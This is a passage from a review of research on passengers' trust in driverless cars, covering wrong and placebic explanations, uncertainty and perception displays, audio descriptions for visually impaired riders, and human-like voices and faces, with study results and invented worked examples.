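Participants' comments suggest that most noticed the frequent errors. On the ride with 50% errors, 25 of the 39 described the explanations as implausible, compared with three on the ride with 5%. One participant wanted to look at the buildings but kept watching the road to make sure the car was making the right decisions.

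The eye-tracking averages fit that comment. When half the messages were wrong, participants' gaze stayed closest to that of a researcher who had watched the lane and the relevant traffic. If this pattern holds, the errors made passengers monitor the car more closely, changing their reliance on it as well as how they felt. But Omeiza and colleagues describe the opposite pattern in their discussion, so the result needs replicating.

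Each type of message was also tested on a different route, so events on the road may have affected the ratings. On the ride with vague messages, for instance, one participant thought that oncoming vehicles were about to hit the car. Every ride included explanations, so the experiment can't show whether vague ones are better than none.

### Less confidence in identical driving

*What Did My Car Say?*, a video experiment that Kaufman and colleagues presented in 2025, more cleanly separates the effect of explanations from the effect of driving. The 232 participants lived in the United States and had an average age of 23.6. Each watched nine short scenes of an automated car dealing with situations such as roadworks or a driver who cut in. They saw every scene three times, with the same driving but a different explanation each time. The explanations appeared on the dashboard and were played aloud.

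In one scene, the car brakes for a pedestrian. The accurate message was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." A second version gave the right action but the wrong reason, a cyclist. The last version, that the car was merging right because of a cyclist, got both wrong.

| | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the car's driving (0 to 10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
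| Comfort relying on the car (0 to 10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0 to 10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Would rely on the car rather than take control | 37% | 24% | 16% |

All these differences were statistically reliable. People disliked the wrong explanations and also lost confidence in the car's driving, even though the driving had not changed.

Some misstated actions, such as a turn into traffic, would have caused a crash if the car had carried them out. Confidence in the driving was 0.45 points lower after these than after misstated actions that would have been harmless.

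Participants' general trust in automated vehicles did not reliably change over the session, but they ended it less sure they understood why such vehicles make their decisions. The errors seem to have affected their judgement of the particular car more than their attitude to the technology. By contrast, the simulator drivers whose car repeatedly tailgated became much less likely to agree that they would feel safe in automated vehicles.

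The study design may have exaggerated the effect. Participants saw each scene three times with only the explanation changed, so they had little other reason to change their ratings. They also said afterwards that accurate explanations mattered more than driving ability in their decisions to rely on the car. But the car drove well in every video, so they had no reason to vary those decisions based on its driving.

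### Are passengers wrong to lose confidence?

These results may mean that wrong explanations cause under-trust, because passengers trust the car less after errors that don't affect its driving. For example, the car braked for the pedestrian even though the message misidentified them.

An experiment outside driving gives this reading some support. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) had people use software that classified images and explained its answers. When the explanations made little sense to a human, people underestimated how accurate the software was, whatever accuracy they had observed.

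Alternatively, passengers may be right to treat a wrong explanation as a sign that the car's perception is weak. They rarely see driving errors, so a misidentified pedestrian is one of the few clues they get to what the car has detected. Omeiza and colleagues point out that bicycles and motorcycles look alike but can move very differently, so a car that confuses them may later respond badly in more complicated traffic.

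People's reactions were roughly in proportion to the errors. They lost more confidence when the misstated action would have caused a crash, and a single harmless error in 22 messages had no detectable negative effect compared with vague messages. These reactions seem sensible, but they don't settle whether people's trust was calibrated, since people might also react more strongly to dangerous-sounding messages simply because those messages are more frightening.

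A wrong explanation may reveal a wrong detection if the car bases its explanations on the same detections that guide its driving. But if a separate program generates the explanations, as in Omeiza and colleagues' system, the mistake may exist only in that program.

The connection between an explanation and the driving plan can be weak even when one model produces both. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) studied models that take in camera images and text, write out their reasoning and then plan a path. When they trained versions of these models on about 50,000 examples from real driving, leaving out the written reasoning barely changed the quality of the plans, while leaving out information about the car's own movement and its route made them much worse. A version trained without images or reasoning planned at least as well as the complete one.

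Song and colleagues conclude that the models' reasoning is a by-product of training and does not produce the plan. Whether such a model's explanation is right or wrong would therefore be poor evidence of whether its plan is good. But these were research models, not the software in commercial cars. Passengers would also have more reason to distrust a car if they learned it could plan just as well without visual input from the road than if it gave them a wrong message.

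Explanation errors could still predict driving errors without causing them, because fog or glare might cause both. The most direct test is to count how often the two errors occur together. As an invented example, suppose engineers check 10,000 situations for each of two cars. Each car gives a wrong explanation in 500 of them and makes 40 driving errors.

| | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Driving errors in the 500 situations with a wrong explanation | 21 (4.2%) | 2 (0.4%) |
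| Driving errors in the 9,500 situations with a correct explanation | 19 (0.2%) | 38 (0.4%) |

In car A, a driving error is 21 times as likely when the explanation is wrong as when it is right, so passengers are right to become more wary after a wrong explanation. In car B, an error is no more likely when the explanation is wrong, so a passenger who loses confidence after a wrong explanation has been misled. Even car A drives without error in about 96% of the situations where its explanation is wrong, so a passenger could still overreact.

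Researchers would also need to know what passengers infer from the errors. They could tell half the passengers in car B, truthfully, that a separate program writes the messages and that its mistakes don't predict driving errors. If those passengers still lost as much confidence as the rest, they would be reacting to the errors themselves rather than reasoning about the car's perception. Researchers could also ask how much passengers trust the car in different situations. A passenger who hears a pedestrian described as a cyclist has some reason to trust the car less at crossings, but hardly any reason to trust it less on an empty motorway.

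Kaufman and colleagues suggest that cars could show separate indicators for the explanation system and the driving system, so that passengers don't judge one by the other. They acknowledge that this would mislead passengers if the two systems were connected. In car A, for example, an indicator showing that the driving was unaffected would reassure passengers when they had reason to worry.

### Empty explanations

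Passengers who are watching the road can notice a wrong explanation. A vague message such as "Adjusting speed for your safety" is harder to check because it would fit almost anything the car did. Researchers call these placebic explanations because they have the form of a reason but contain no new information.

The idea comes from a 1978 experiment by Langer and colleagues at a library copying machine. A researcher asked to go ahead of people who were about to use it. When the favour was small, 60% agreed if the researcher gave no reason and 94% agreed if the researcher claimed to be in a rush. But 93% also agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a copying machine.

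*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) looked for the same effect in a diet app. Thirty people used the app to plan meals for an imagined mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten received no explanations, ten received real ones, and ten received empty ones, such as a statement that the app needed their details "because they are necessary for the algorithm".

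| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The empty explanations seem to have affected both what people chose and what they reported, but the groups were very small and everyone had a background in information technology. Choosing a bad lunch also carries little risk, and passengers may examine an explanation more carefully when their safety depends on it.

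Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, tested whether people learn anything from such messages. They asked 189 people to choose the best age for Americans in various circumstances to claim Social Security, the state pension. After each of ten practice cases, one group saw a useful explanation, for example that a person with a long lifespan should claim later to get larger monthly payments. Another group saw an empty one, for example that claiming at 70 "produces the most benefits". A third group saw only the right answer.

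When tested without help, people who had seen useful explanations were wrong by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 years for those who had seen empty explanations and 2.87 for those who had seen none. People were equally satisfied with the software whether its explanations had been useful or empty, so asking only about satisfaction would have missed the difference in learning.

Empty explanations did not make people more satisfied with the practice than no explanations at all. Plausible explanations can also fail to persuade. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, with the help of an AI's predictions. Fewer people followed the AI when it came with bogus explanations than when it came with none, perhaps because an explanation gives people something to disagree with.

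Even genuine explanations can lower trust. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), an experiment with software that acts on programmed beliefs and goals, people trusted a trustworthy system less when it gave full explanations than when it gave none. The researchers suspect that the explanations were too long or complicated. So a rise or fall in trust after an explanation doesn't show that people have learned anything about the system.

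This makes it hard to interpret gains in trust from fluent explanations in cars. *What's Happening* reports that its language-model system, which explains a car's actions to passengers, raised trust by more than 30% in ordinary environments. That gain could come from the content of the messages or simply from hearing an articulate voice. Eiband and colleagues recommend comparing real explanations with empty ones as well as with silence. In a car, researchers could compare silence, an empty message such as "Adjusting speed for your safety" and a real explanation such as "Slowing because fog is reducing camera range", then test whether passengers could predict where the car would struggle. They could test scripted reassurance such as Waymo's in the same way.

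Explanations written by language models are also hard to evaluate. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a system in which language models interpret passengers' commands and explain the car's decisions. Its developers warn that the output may still be inconsistent at times. They judged the explanations qualitatively because there was no standard automatic measure for real-time messages to passengers. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* notes that passengers may rate a talking car highly even while trying to get around its refusal to speed.

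Harm may also build up over time. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025), a theoretical paper, argues that people who come to trust an AI through facile explanations may ask for fewer explanations later. A passenger who stops asking why the car brakes loses one way to discover when it brakes for the wrong reasons.

### Can a company defend hiding harmless errors?

The best argument for hiding harmless errors is that passengers in a driverless car can do little about them. A passenger who hears the car call a pedestrian a cyclist can't correct the mistake, and may feel anxious for the rest of the ride or stop the car unnecessarily. One participant in Omeiza and colleagues' study said the car seemed to understand its surroundings better when it used general terms such as "vehicle", which made them less anxious.

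But the experiment only weakly supports hiding errors. Anxiety was almost the same with vague messages (2.81) as with specific messages that were wrong 5% of the time (2.79), so hiding errors at this realistic rate had no detectable benefit. Vague messages reduced anxiety only compared with a car that misdescribed something in half its messages, and passengers in that car have the most reason to want to know about its errors. Six participants also found the vague messages unintelligible.

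Vague messages can also stop passengers from telling how well a car perceives its surroundings. With specific messages, perceived safety differed by 1.07 points between the rides with 5% and 50% errors. If both cars had used only words like "vehicle" and "road user", passengers could not have used the messages to tell the cars apart. They would have missed a useful warning if the errors predicted driving trouble, as in car A, but been spared needless worry if they didn't, as in car B.

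Leaving out a detail is easier to defend when the detail doesn't affect the car's decision. If the software can't reliably distinguish a van from a car, "vehicle ahead" accurately describes what it has detected, and the car would stop for either. "Stopping because of the traffic sign" is harder to defend because it omits the reason for stopping, which is that the light is red. One participant asked for this information.

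It is also unclear who should decide that an error is harmless. The company knows the most about the software but benefits from keeping passengers calm. Eiband and colleagues quote the researcher Adrian Weller's worry that companies might use empty explanations "as a psychological tool to soothe users". They compare this to dark patterns, interface designs that trick people, but think an empty explanation could be an acceptable placeholder until a real one is ready. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) warns that people who discover that an AI's explanations don't reflect how it works may lose trust in it even where it deserves trust.

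Omeiza and colleagues favour adapting explanations to their audience, and argue that honesty, user autonomy and informed consent should guide what companies disclose. Passengers might hear "vehicle ahead" and be able to ask for more detail. Remote operators might see the misidentifications that could tell them when to step in, and engineers might use the full record to improve detection. For passengers to meaningfully consent to simplified messages, the company would have to tell them that it simplifies. It would also have to publish how often explanation errors coincide with driving errors, because otherwise nobody outside the company could check that the errors it hides are harmless.

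## Showing what the car detects and how sure it is

A spoken message describes one or two things the car has detected, such as a pedestrian or a red light. A screen can show the whole scene, and passengers can check it against the view through the window. Researchers have also built displays that show how sure the car is of what it has detected, or of its ability to handle the situation.

### From the sensors to the screen

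The car produces the picture on the screen through a series of processing steps, each of which can lose or distort information. Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019) list some of the causes in *Automation Transparency*, including noisy sensors, time lags, simplified calculations and the drawing of the display itself. For a pedestrian near the road, the steps might run as follows.

1. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) record the scene. Fog scatters the laser pulses, and a parked van may hide the pedestrian completely.
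2. Software groups the measurements into objects and gives each one a type, a position and a confidence score. It discards objects that score below a threshold, which removes false alarms but also some real people.
3. The software predicts where each object will go and plans a path. It may locate the pedestrian correctly but wrongly predict that she will wait at the kerb.
4. The screen shows some of the objects as simple figures. A plain figure leaves out the confidence score and the prediction.

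A person shown on the screen is good evidence that the car has detected something, but weaker evidence that it will respond well. If the car fails to detect a pedestrian, the screen shows only empty road there. Passengers can notice the omission only by looking out and seeing the pedestrian, which they can't do in thick fog or while reading. Even if they notice it, they can't be sure the car missed the pedestrian, because designers may leave detected objects off the screen to avoid clutter.

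Designers can show passengers some of the car's uncertainty. *Uncertainty on Display* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Tesla's and Waymo's screens show some objects only as an ambiguous white dot. In an automotive experiment with tactile signals, people performed better when the signals included uncertain detections than when the system left out detections below a set confidence level.

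### Who benefits from a fuller picture

Hartwich and colleagues (2021) put 50 people aged 20 to 38 in the passenger seat of a simulated driverless car. Each took the same 7-km ride three times. On one ride, the screen showed only a speedometer. On another, it constantly showed the road users, signs and traffic lights the car had detected, with a countdown to the next manoeuvre. On the remaining ride, this fuller display appeared ten seconds before each of nine complicated situations, such as a junction, and disappeared afterwards, so it was on for about a quarter of the ride.

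Passengers trusted the car more when it showed the fuller picture, either permanently or only in complicated situations, than when it showed the speedometer alone. They also felt safer and more comfortable, and thought they understood the driving better. People who had trusted automated vehicles less beforehand gained more in comfort and perceived safety, and they tended to prefer the permanent picture. The more trusting group felt safest and most comfortable when the picture appeared only in complicated situations. Gains on the trust questionnaire did not differ reliably between the two groups.

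During the rides, passengers pressed a lever harder the more uncomfortable they felt. Discomfort was highest at junctions and around other road users, and the permanent and occasional pictures reduced it about equally. Showing the picture on quiet stretches had no detectable effect on discomfort, probably because passengers felt so little there to begin with.

Hartwich and colleagues were studying unnecessary distrust, and the car drove without error on every ride, so the extra trust was probably deserved. But a worse car's screen could be just as reassuring. If a car detects 95% of cyclists and passes 20 of them on each ride, it will detect and display all 20 on more than a third of rides.

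### Marking road users on the windscreen

An augmented reality display can outline a real pedestrian, so people don't have to match a figure on the dashboard with someone on the pavement. *Augmented Reality Displays for Communicating Uncertainty Information in Automated Driving* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2018) argues that this should take less mental effort. It also warns that ordinary text or symbols projected onto the windscreen can draw drivers' attention away from the road ahead.

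Outlining the road users a car has detected could help passengers calibrate their trust, because an unmarked pedestrian stands out when everyone else has an outline. But outlines might also draw attention to the road users the car has detected and away from any it has missed. In fog, an outline may be the only sign of a vehicle ahead, in which case passengers can't check whether it is correct.

Colley, Aescht and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Auditory Information for People With Visual Impairments*, list earlier designs that highlighted vehicles in bad weather, showed what pedestrians intended to do, or drew predicted paths. They note that researchers proposed highlighting the car's abilities as a way to improve trust, and showing its uncertainty as a way to calibrate trust. Wintersberger and colleagues stated the first aim in the title of their 2017 paper, *Traffic Augmentation as a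 Means to Increase Trust in Automated Driving Systems*.

### Turning uncertainty into a signal

An uncertainty display needs a number to show. One way to get it is to measure a condition that weakens the sensors. In *Automation Transparency*, Kunze and colleagues converted visibility in simulated fog into a heartbeat on the instrument panel, using a straight-line relationship:

heart rate = 140 − 90 × (visibility − 91) / 915

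The heart beat 140 times a minute when drivers could see 91 metres and 50 times a minute when they could see 1,006 metres.

The car can also calculate how close it is to a known limit. Lane-centring may give up on a tight bend because the sideways acceleration is too high. Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, propose predicting this from the car's speed and the radius of the bend ahead:

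sideways acceleration = speed² / radius

Suppose lane-centring works up to a lateral acceleration of 3 m/s² and the bend has a radius of 200 metres. At 90 km/h (25 metres per second), the lateral acceleration would be 3.1 m/s², so the display should warn the driver. At 85 km/h it would be 2.8 m/s², and lane-centring should still work.

Detection software also produces confidence scores, such as 0.90 for a pedestrian. But it can't score a pedestrian it hasn't detected, so a display based only on these scores, like the perception screen, can't show what the car has missed. A display that responds to fog can still warn people that the car may be missing something.

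Designers then have to present the number so that people can take it in quickly. In 2013, Beller and colleagues used an uncertain-looking face, and Helldin and colleagues used seven bars on the instrument panel. For a windscreen display, Kunze and colleagues (2018) asked 46 people to sort three versions of an overlay by urgency for each of 11 visual features, such as size, colour and flashing speed. People agreed most about colour. Their average sorting score, where 1 was best, was 0.96 for colours marking uncertainty about steering and 0.99 for colours marking uncertainty about speed and distance, compared with 0.75 and 0.52 for coarseness of texture. In two online video experiments from 2023, with 280 and 238 people, colour also conveyed uncertainty best.

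Kunze and colleagues asked about urgency because people in their pilot tests had struggled with the concepts of system uncertainty and reliability. A red overlay may therefore get drivers' attention without giving them much sense of how likely the car is to fail.

A single signal for the whole car can also hide which part of the driving the car is unsure about. If it is unsure of the lane markings but not of the distance to the vehicle ahead, a driver could steer and leave the speed control on. Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019) studied separate signals for individual driving functions in *Function-Specific Uncertainty Communication in Automated Driving*. More signals take more effort to follow, and in the doctoral thesis *Enhancing User Experience and Safety in the Context of Automated Driving*, Kunze (2019) concludes that designers should pay particular attention to drivers' workload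 when they add this detail.

### Trust, glances and take-overs

In Helldin and colleagues' experiment, drivers who saw the seven bars spent more time on other tasks than drivers who didn't, but took over faster when they had to. The bars seem to have helped them choose when to look away. In Beller and colleagues' experiment, drivers who saw the uncertain face had more time to spare before a collision when the automation failed. They also trusted the automation more, so warning drivers about a car's limits doesn't necessarily lower their trust.

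Kunze and colleagues tested the heartbeat display in a simulator with 34 people, half of whom had the display. Everyone used conditional automation on a motorway for 20 minutes while searching for targets on a tablet. The fog thickened and cleared during the drive, and all the drivers could see it. At the end, in the thickest fog, the car issued a take-over request seven seconds before it would have hit a stopped vehicle.

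| | No display | Heartbeat display |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in trust with each of three steps from thick fog to clear air (0 to 100 scale) | 0.6 | 15.9 |
| Questions about the driving situation answered correctly | 49% | 68% |
| Shortest time to collision during the take-over | 1.64 s | 2.77 s |
| Strongest sideways acceleration during the take-over | 2.45 m/s² | 1.64 m/s² |
| Time to first reaction | 2.36 s | 2.09 s |
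| Effort (1 to 7) | 3.71 | 5.53 |

The heartbeat greatly improved resolution. Drivers who had it trusted the car much less in thick fog than in clear air, while those without it trusted the car about equally in both. Seeing the fog through the windscreen was apparently not enough to make them think about its effect on the sensors.

Their reliance changed too. When the fog thickened before the take-over request, drivers with the heartbeat spent 22 percentage points more of their time looking at the road and 22 points less looking at the tablet. The other drivers' glances didn't reliably change. Drivers with the heartbeat also kept further from a collision and swerved less sharply, though the difference in reaction time could be due to chance.

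The display also took up attention. Drivers spent about 12% of the time before the take-over request looking at it, and they solved fewer search tasks than the other group even in clear air. Helldin and colleagues' drivers, in contrast, did more of their other tasks. The results may differ because Kunze and colleagues' drivers were doing a demanding visual task and had to keep checking the heartbeat for changes, which they disliked.

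Kunze later developed a display that people could notice without looking straight at it. It required fewer glances and less effort than the heartbeat display while keeping the benefits for trust and driving. Kunze and colleagues had also proposed combining lights at the edge of the driver's vision with vibrations in the seat.

Everyone in the heartbeat experiment encountered the fog in the same order and had one take-over, so it is unclear how far the results extend to other conditions. *Investigating factors influencing takeover performance in conditionally automated driving* points out that researchers often study traffic, other tasks and communication separately, although these influences depend on one another.

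### Three weeks with a reliability display

Monsaingeon and colleagues tested a reliability display over a longer period. Forty people aged 39 to 65 used supervised automation in a simulator in three sessions over three weeks. Some had a basic screen showing which functions were on. The others also had a cloud that grew and turned from yellow to red as the car approached a limit, plus written advice, sounds, and steering wheel vibrations. In each of the main drives, the automation handled 16 events and gave up steering, or both steering and speed control, in four.

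| | Basic screen | Reliability display |
|---|---|---|
| Median change in trust from first to last main drive (1 to 10 scale) | 0 | +1 |
| Knew that the car can't handle every bend (0 to 10) | 4.30 | 6.24 |
| Knew that the car can't always brake to match the vehicle ahead (0 to 10) | 2.00 | 3.76 |
| Distance from lane centre after the automation gave up in fog | 0.43 m | 0.29 m |
| Workload (0 to 60) | 16.2 | 21.6 |

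Monsaingeon and colleagues had predicted that the display would increase trust, and they suggest that more information reassures drivers. But both groups had the same automation, so the increase was an improvement only if drivers had trusted it too little before. The answers about braking suggest that many already trusted it enough or too much. Even with the reliability display and a tutorial that covered traffic jams, the average answer was on the wrong side of the midpoint. Some of these drivers probably trusted the brakes too much while their trust in the whole system was rising.

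Drivers with the reliability display knew more about bends but steered no better on them, and they steered better in fog without knowing more about it. Monsaingeon and colleagues suggest that drivers had time to read the messages before bends, whereas in fog they reacted to the cloud at the edge of their vision. They may be right, but the display combined so many signals that the experiment can't show which ones helped.

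### When the car is confident and wrong

An uncertainty display can calibrate trust only if the car's confidence is accurate, meaning, for example, that the car copes with about 90% of the situations it scores at 0.90. Otherwise, a driver whose trust follows the display will trust the car too much or too little.

Suppose a lorry has overturned across the road. The car's software was trained on hardly any examples of this, and it classifies the lorry as a bridge with clear road underneath. Its confidence stays high because it treats the scene as ordinary. In this invented example, the driver with the display trusts the car exactly as much as the display suggests.

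| Situation | Capability | Trust without display | Gap | Trust with display | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 0.99 | 0.90 | −0.09 | 0.98 | −0.01 |
| Thick fog | 0.70 | 0.90 | +0.20 | 0.72 | +0.02 |
| Overturned lorry | 0.20 | 0.90 | +0.70 | 0.98 | +0.78 |

The display nearly removes the error on the clear road and in fog, but increases over-trust where the car is most likely to crash.

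The effect on reliance could be more serious, because drivers may use a reassuring display as a reason to look away. Suppose drivers without a display watch the road 60% of the time. With one, they watch it 90% of the time when the display signals doubt and 40% of the time when it doesn't. If the display signals doubt before a share *f* of the car's failures, the chance that a driver is looking away when the car fails is

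0.10 × *f* + 0.60 × (1 − *f*)

Without the display, drivers are looking away in 40% of failures. The display therefore helps only if it warns of more than 40% of failures. If it warns of 80%, drivers will be looking away in 20% of failures, half as many as before, but if it warns of only 20%, they will be looking away in 50% and would be safer without it. Drivers may also learn to ignore a display that signals doubt too often.

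Experiments with scripted failures can't measure how many real failures a display would warn of. Kunze and colleagues' heartbeat display was at its fastest before the only take-over request, and Monsaingeon and colleagues designed their cloud display to appear before the automation reached its limits. The good results therefore show the benefits of a display that warns accurately.

An experiment by Luo and colleagues suggests how people might respond to an inaccurate confidence display, although it involved pedestrians rather than passengers. In virtual reality, 26 people crossed a street in front of a driverless car. In some trials, a sign on the car showed its confidence as either 90% or 20%. The researchers had chosen these numbers, and the car stopped every time. People still viewed the car more favourably when the sign showed 90%. A company could probably get the same effect from passengers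 by displaying higher numbers without improving the car.

Engineers can check whether the displayed confidence is accurate by grouping recorded situations by the confidence shown and counting how often the car handled them successfully in each group. They would have to include failures caused by objects the software never detected, because these are some of its most dangerous mistakes.

### Hearing what is around the car

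Passengers who can't see a screen need the information in another form, and may be unable to check it by looking at the street. Colley and colleagues tested sounds and speech in an online study with 35 people, 12 of whom had visual impairments. Each person experienced a six-minute video ride in a driverless car three times. One version gave only safety-relevant signals. A fuller version added the car's manoeuvres and route news, such as a road closure. The fullest also described landmarks and the surroundings at the destination.

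Average trust was 3.10 out of 5 with the safety signals alone, 3.97 with the middle version and 3.94 with the fullest. Colley and colleagues conclude that the benefits level off at the middle version. Participants with visual impairments found the fullest version less practical than the middle version, while sighted participants rated the two about equally.

Participants' needs differed in ways that these averages don't show. One participant with a visual impairment wanted to switch off the sightseeing information. Another, who was blind, valued the description of the destination and wanted more information, including the car's speed and how much of the journey was complete. Blind passengers need to know whether the car has brought them to the right place and what they will meet when they get out.

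A sighted participant worried that if the car made no sound when a pedestrian appeared, passengers might think it had missed the person. A blind passenger might not know the pedestrian was there, because the car does not announce a pedestrian it fails to detect, just as it does not show one on a screen.

Colley and colleagues left out information about the car's uncertainty on the grounds that passengers with disabilities can't take over the driving and aren't allowed to. But a blind passenger about to open the door still has good reason to ask how sure the car is that no cyclist is coming.

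## Voices, names and faces

A warning about a cyclist can come from an anonymous recording or from a character with a name, a personality and a face on the dashboard. Such human-like features can create social presence, the feeling of being with another mind. *The Agent Is Not Your Driver* (Hardin, 2026) lists three characters that carmakers already offer: NIO's NOMI, MINI's Spike and Mercedes-Benz's MBUX Virtual Assistant. They mostly run the information and entertainment system, but Hardin expects them to start talking about the driving too.

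Simple cues can make a machine seem to have a mind. *ChatGPT on the Road* (Bond, Choe and colleagues, 2025) describes ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist using scripted rules and gave people an uncanny sense of being understood. *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* describes an experiment in which young adults trusted a customer service program more when it called itself "I" and paused before replying.

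### From a voice to trust in the driving

Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014), in *The Mind in the Machine*, propose a route from human-like features to trust.

1. A name, a gender or a voice leads people to attribute a mind to the car. This can mean a capacity to think and plan, a capacity to feel, or both.
2. A car that seems to think and sense its surroundings also seems better able to control what it does, so people judge it more competent.
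3. People who judge the car competent expect it to drive well, and so they trust it.

The theory is about how competent a machine seems rather than how kind, so Waytz and colleagues predict that a military robot would seem more lethal, and more sinister, if it appeared able to think.

With human drivers, the second step is usually sound. A taxi driver who pays attention and thinks ahead will probably drive better than one who doesn't, and a passenger can get some sense of this by talking to the driver. In a self-driving car, the software that produces the voice may be entirely separate from the software that steers.

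### A car named Iris

Waytz and colleagues tested the theory in a driving simulator with 100 people, with an average age of 26. One group drove a normal car. A second group used a car that could control its own steering and speed, while an experimenter read a script that described its features, suggested when to use them and announced what was about to happen. The third group used the same self-driving car, but it had a name (Iris), a female gender and a recorded human voice that delivered nearly the same script.

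Everyone drove two courses of about six minutes each. After the first, they answered questions about the car, including how smart it was, how well it could sense its surroundings and how much they trusted it. Near the end of the second, another vehicle pulled out and hit them. Waytz and colleagues had designed the crash to be virtually unavoidable and clearly the other driver's fault. They measured how much each participant's heart rate rose, and 42 students rated how startled each participant looked on video. They counted a calmer reaction as greater trust.

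The trust and blame scores below are standardized, so zero is roughly the average for all participants.

| | Normal car | Self-driving car | Iris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived mind (0 to 10) | 2.63 | 5.86 | 7.30 |
| Overall trust | −0.52 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| Self-reported trust | −0.60 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Calmness in the crash (heart rate and startle) | −0.23 | −0.35 | 0.39 |
| Blame for the crash | −0.60 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
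| Time spent looking away | 0.1% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

Overall trust in Iris was 0.48 standard deviations higher than in the plain self-driving car, but self-reported trust did not differ significantly between the two (p = 0.14). The overall score averaged eight questions with the two physical measures, and those two measures account for nearly half of the difference.

Calmness in a crash probably does not measure trust in the car. People said they trusted the plain self-driving car much more than the normal one, yet they were no calmer in it when the other vehicle hit them. Perhaps people in the normal car stayed calm because they were in control, or a familiar voice soothes people whatever they think of the driving. Having the experimenter present as narrator may also have made the plain car more stressful than a recording would have.

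Participants attributed more of a mind to Iris, and a statistical analysis was consistent with this explaining the increase in trust. But the analysis included the normal car, which scored lowest on both mind and trust because it couldn't drive itself. The questions about mind also covered how well the car could anticipate events and plan a route, so they partly measured perceived competence. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the second step of the theory from the first.

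These answers are better evidence of how people understood the car. Iris had the same simulated abilities as the plain car, but people rated its capacity to think and sense 1.44 points higher. The name and voice seem to have made people think the car could perceive more.

Because the two self-driving cars had identical capability, the experiment shows persuasion rather than calibration. Waytz and colleagues asked how much people trusted the car in heavy and light traffic. Comparing those answers could have shown whether Iris affected resolution, but they averaged them into a single score. People looked away from the road equally little in both self-driving cars, so there was also no sign that Iris increased reliance.

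People blamed the car, its designers and its maker less when the car was Iris than when it was the plain car, which could matter to manufacturers. That was reasonable here, because the other driver caused the crash. Waytz and colleagues did not test whether a friendly voice would also reduce blame when the car was at fault. General Motors partly funded the research.

### Voices help and faces hurt, on average

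The meta-analysis *How Does the Anthropomorphism of Automated Vehicles Shape Human Trust?* combines 66 articles with 5,903 participants. Overall, human-like features raised trust by 0.04 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The estimate was 0.30 for features people hear, such as a human voice, and −0.48 for features they see.

These numbers are easier to compare as probabilities. Suppose we pick at random one person who used a car with human-like features and one who used a car without them. The table gives the chance that the first person trusts their car more, assuming trust scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width.

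| | Difference in standard deviations | Chance of higher trust |
|---|---|---|
| Iris against the plain self-driving car | 0.48 | 63% |
| All human-like features | 0.04 | 51% |
| Features people hear | 0.30 | 58% |
| Features people see | −0.48 | 37% |

The average effect is nearly zero, perhaps because opposing effects cancel each other out. But the experiments with faces also differed from those with voices in their cars, tasks and participants, so the features may not explain the whole gap. Adding a face to a particular car therefore won't necessarily lower trust by half a standard deviation.

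According to the meta-analysis, human-like features are not a dependable way to build trust. Superficial and deeper human-likeness did not differ significantly in their effect on trust, and the features tended to raise trust more among older participants. Many experiments in this field recruit people in their twenties, so they may underestimate the effect on older passengers.

### Why the experiments disagree

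Researchers compare human-like features with different alternatives. Ruijten, Terken and Chandramouli (2018), in *Enhancing Trust in Autonomous Vehicles through Intelligent User Interfaces*, found average trust of 4.46 with a conversational interface and 3.70 with a graphical one. The conversational interface also seemed more intelligent to participants. But the interfaces differed in medium as well as human-likeness, so we can't attribute the whole difference in trust to social presence.

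In *Towards Anthropomorphising Autonomous Vehicles*, Wallbridge, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues varied how a driverless car referred to itself. They reported early results from 147 people, who each watched a video of the car overtaking a stopped bus and hitting a pedestrian. Some heard a voice describe the car in the third person ("Vehicle is driving behind a bus"), others heard a character called Avia give the same information using "I" and "we", and a third group heard no speech. A small humanoid robot also appeared in half the videos.

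Avia seemed much warmer than the impersonal voice, but neither the style of speech nor the robot reliably changed trust on either of two questionnaires. Trust in the car was low overall, which makes sense after a crash. The researchers had planned for about 300 participants, so they could have missed a modest effect.

Faces may also work differently in cars than elsewhere. *The Impact of Anthropomorphism in Artificial Intelligence Agents on Human-Agent Trust* (Zhou, Zhao and Zhao) combined 62 studies of AI agents and found a moderate positive correlation between human-likeness and trust. In a meta-analysis of social robots, Xu et al. (2023) found small effects overall but medium to large ones for faces and movement. People look at a social robot to interact with it, but in a car they may want to look at the road, and a face on the dashboard can draw their attention without telling them anything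 about the road.

A face can also seem eerie, especially when it doesn't fit the rest of the machine. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a systematic review, describes an experiment in which a robot talked with people about depression for 15 minutes. Trust fell among those who felt its voice didn't match its body.

Drivers may also object to a human-like character because it feels like someone else taking charge. In *Driving With Agents*, Cheng, Meng and colleagues (2022) had 116 people drive a simulated car themselves with help from a voice assistant. The assistant was either just a head or a full figure with arms and legs, shown on a screen or placed on the dashboard as a physical object. Neither feature affected trust by itself, but people trusted the full figure less as a physical object than on a screen. The analysis linked this to a weaker feeling of control.

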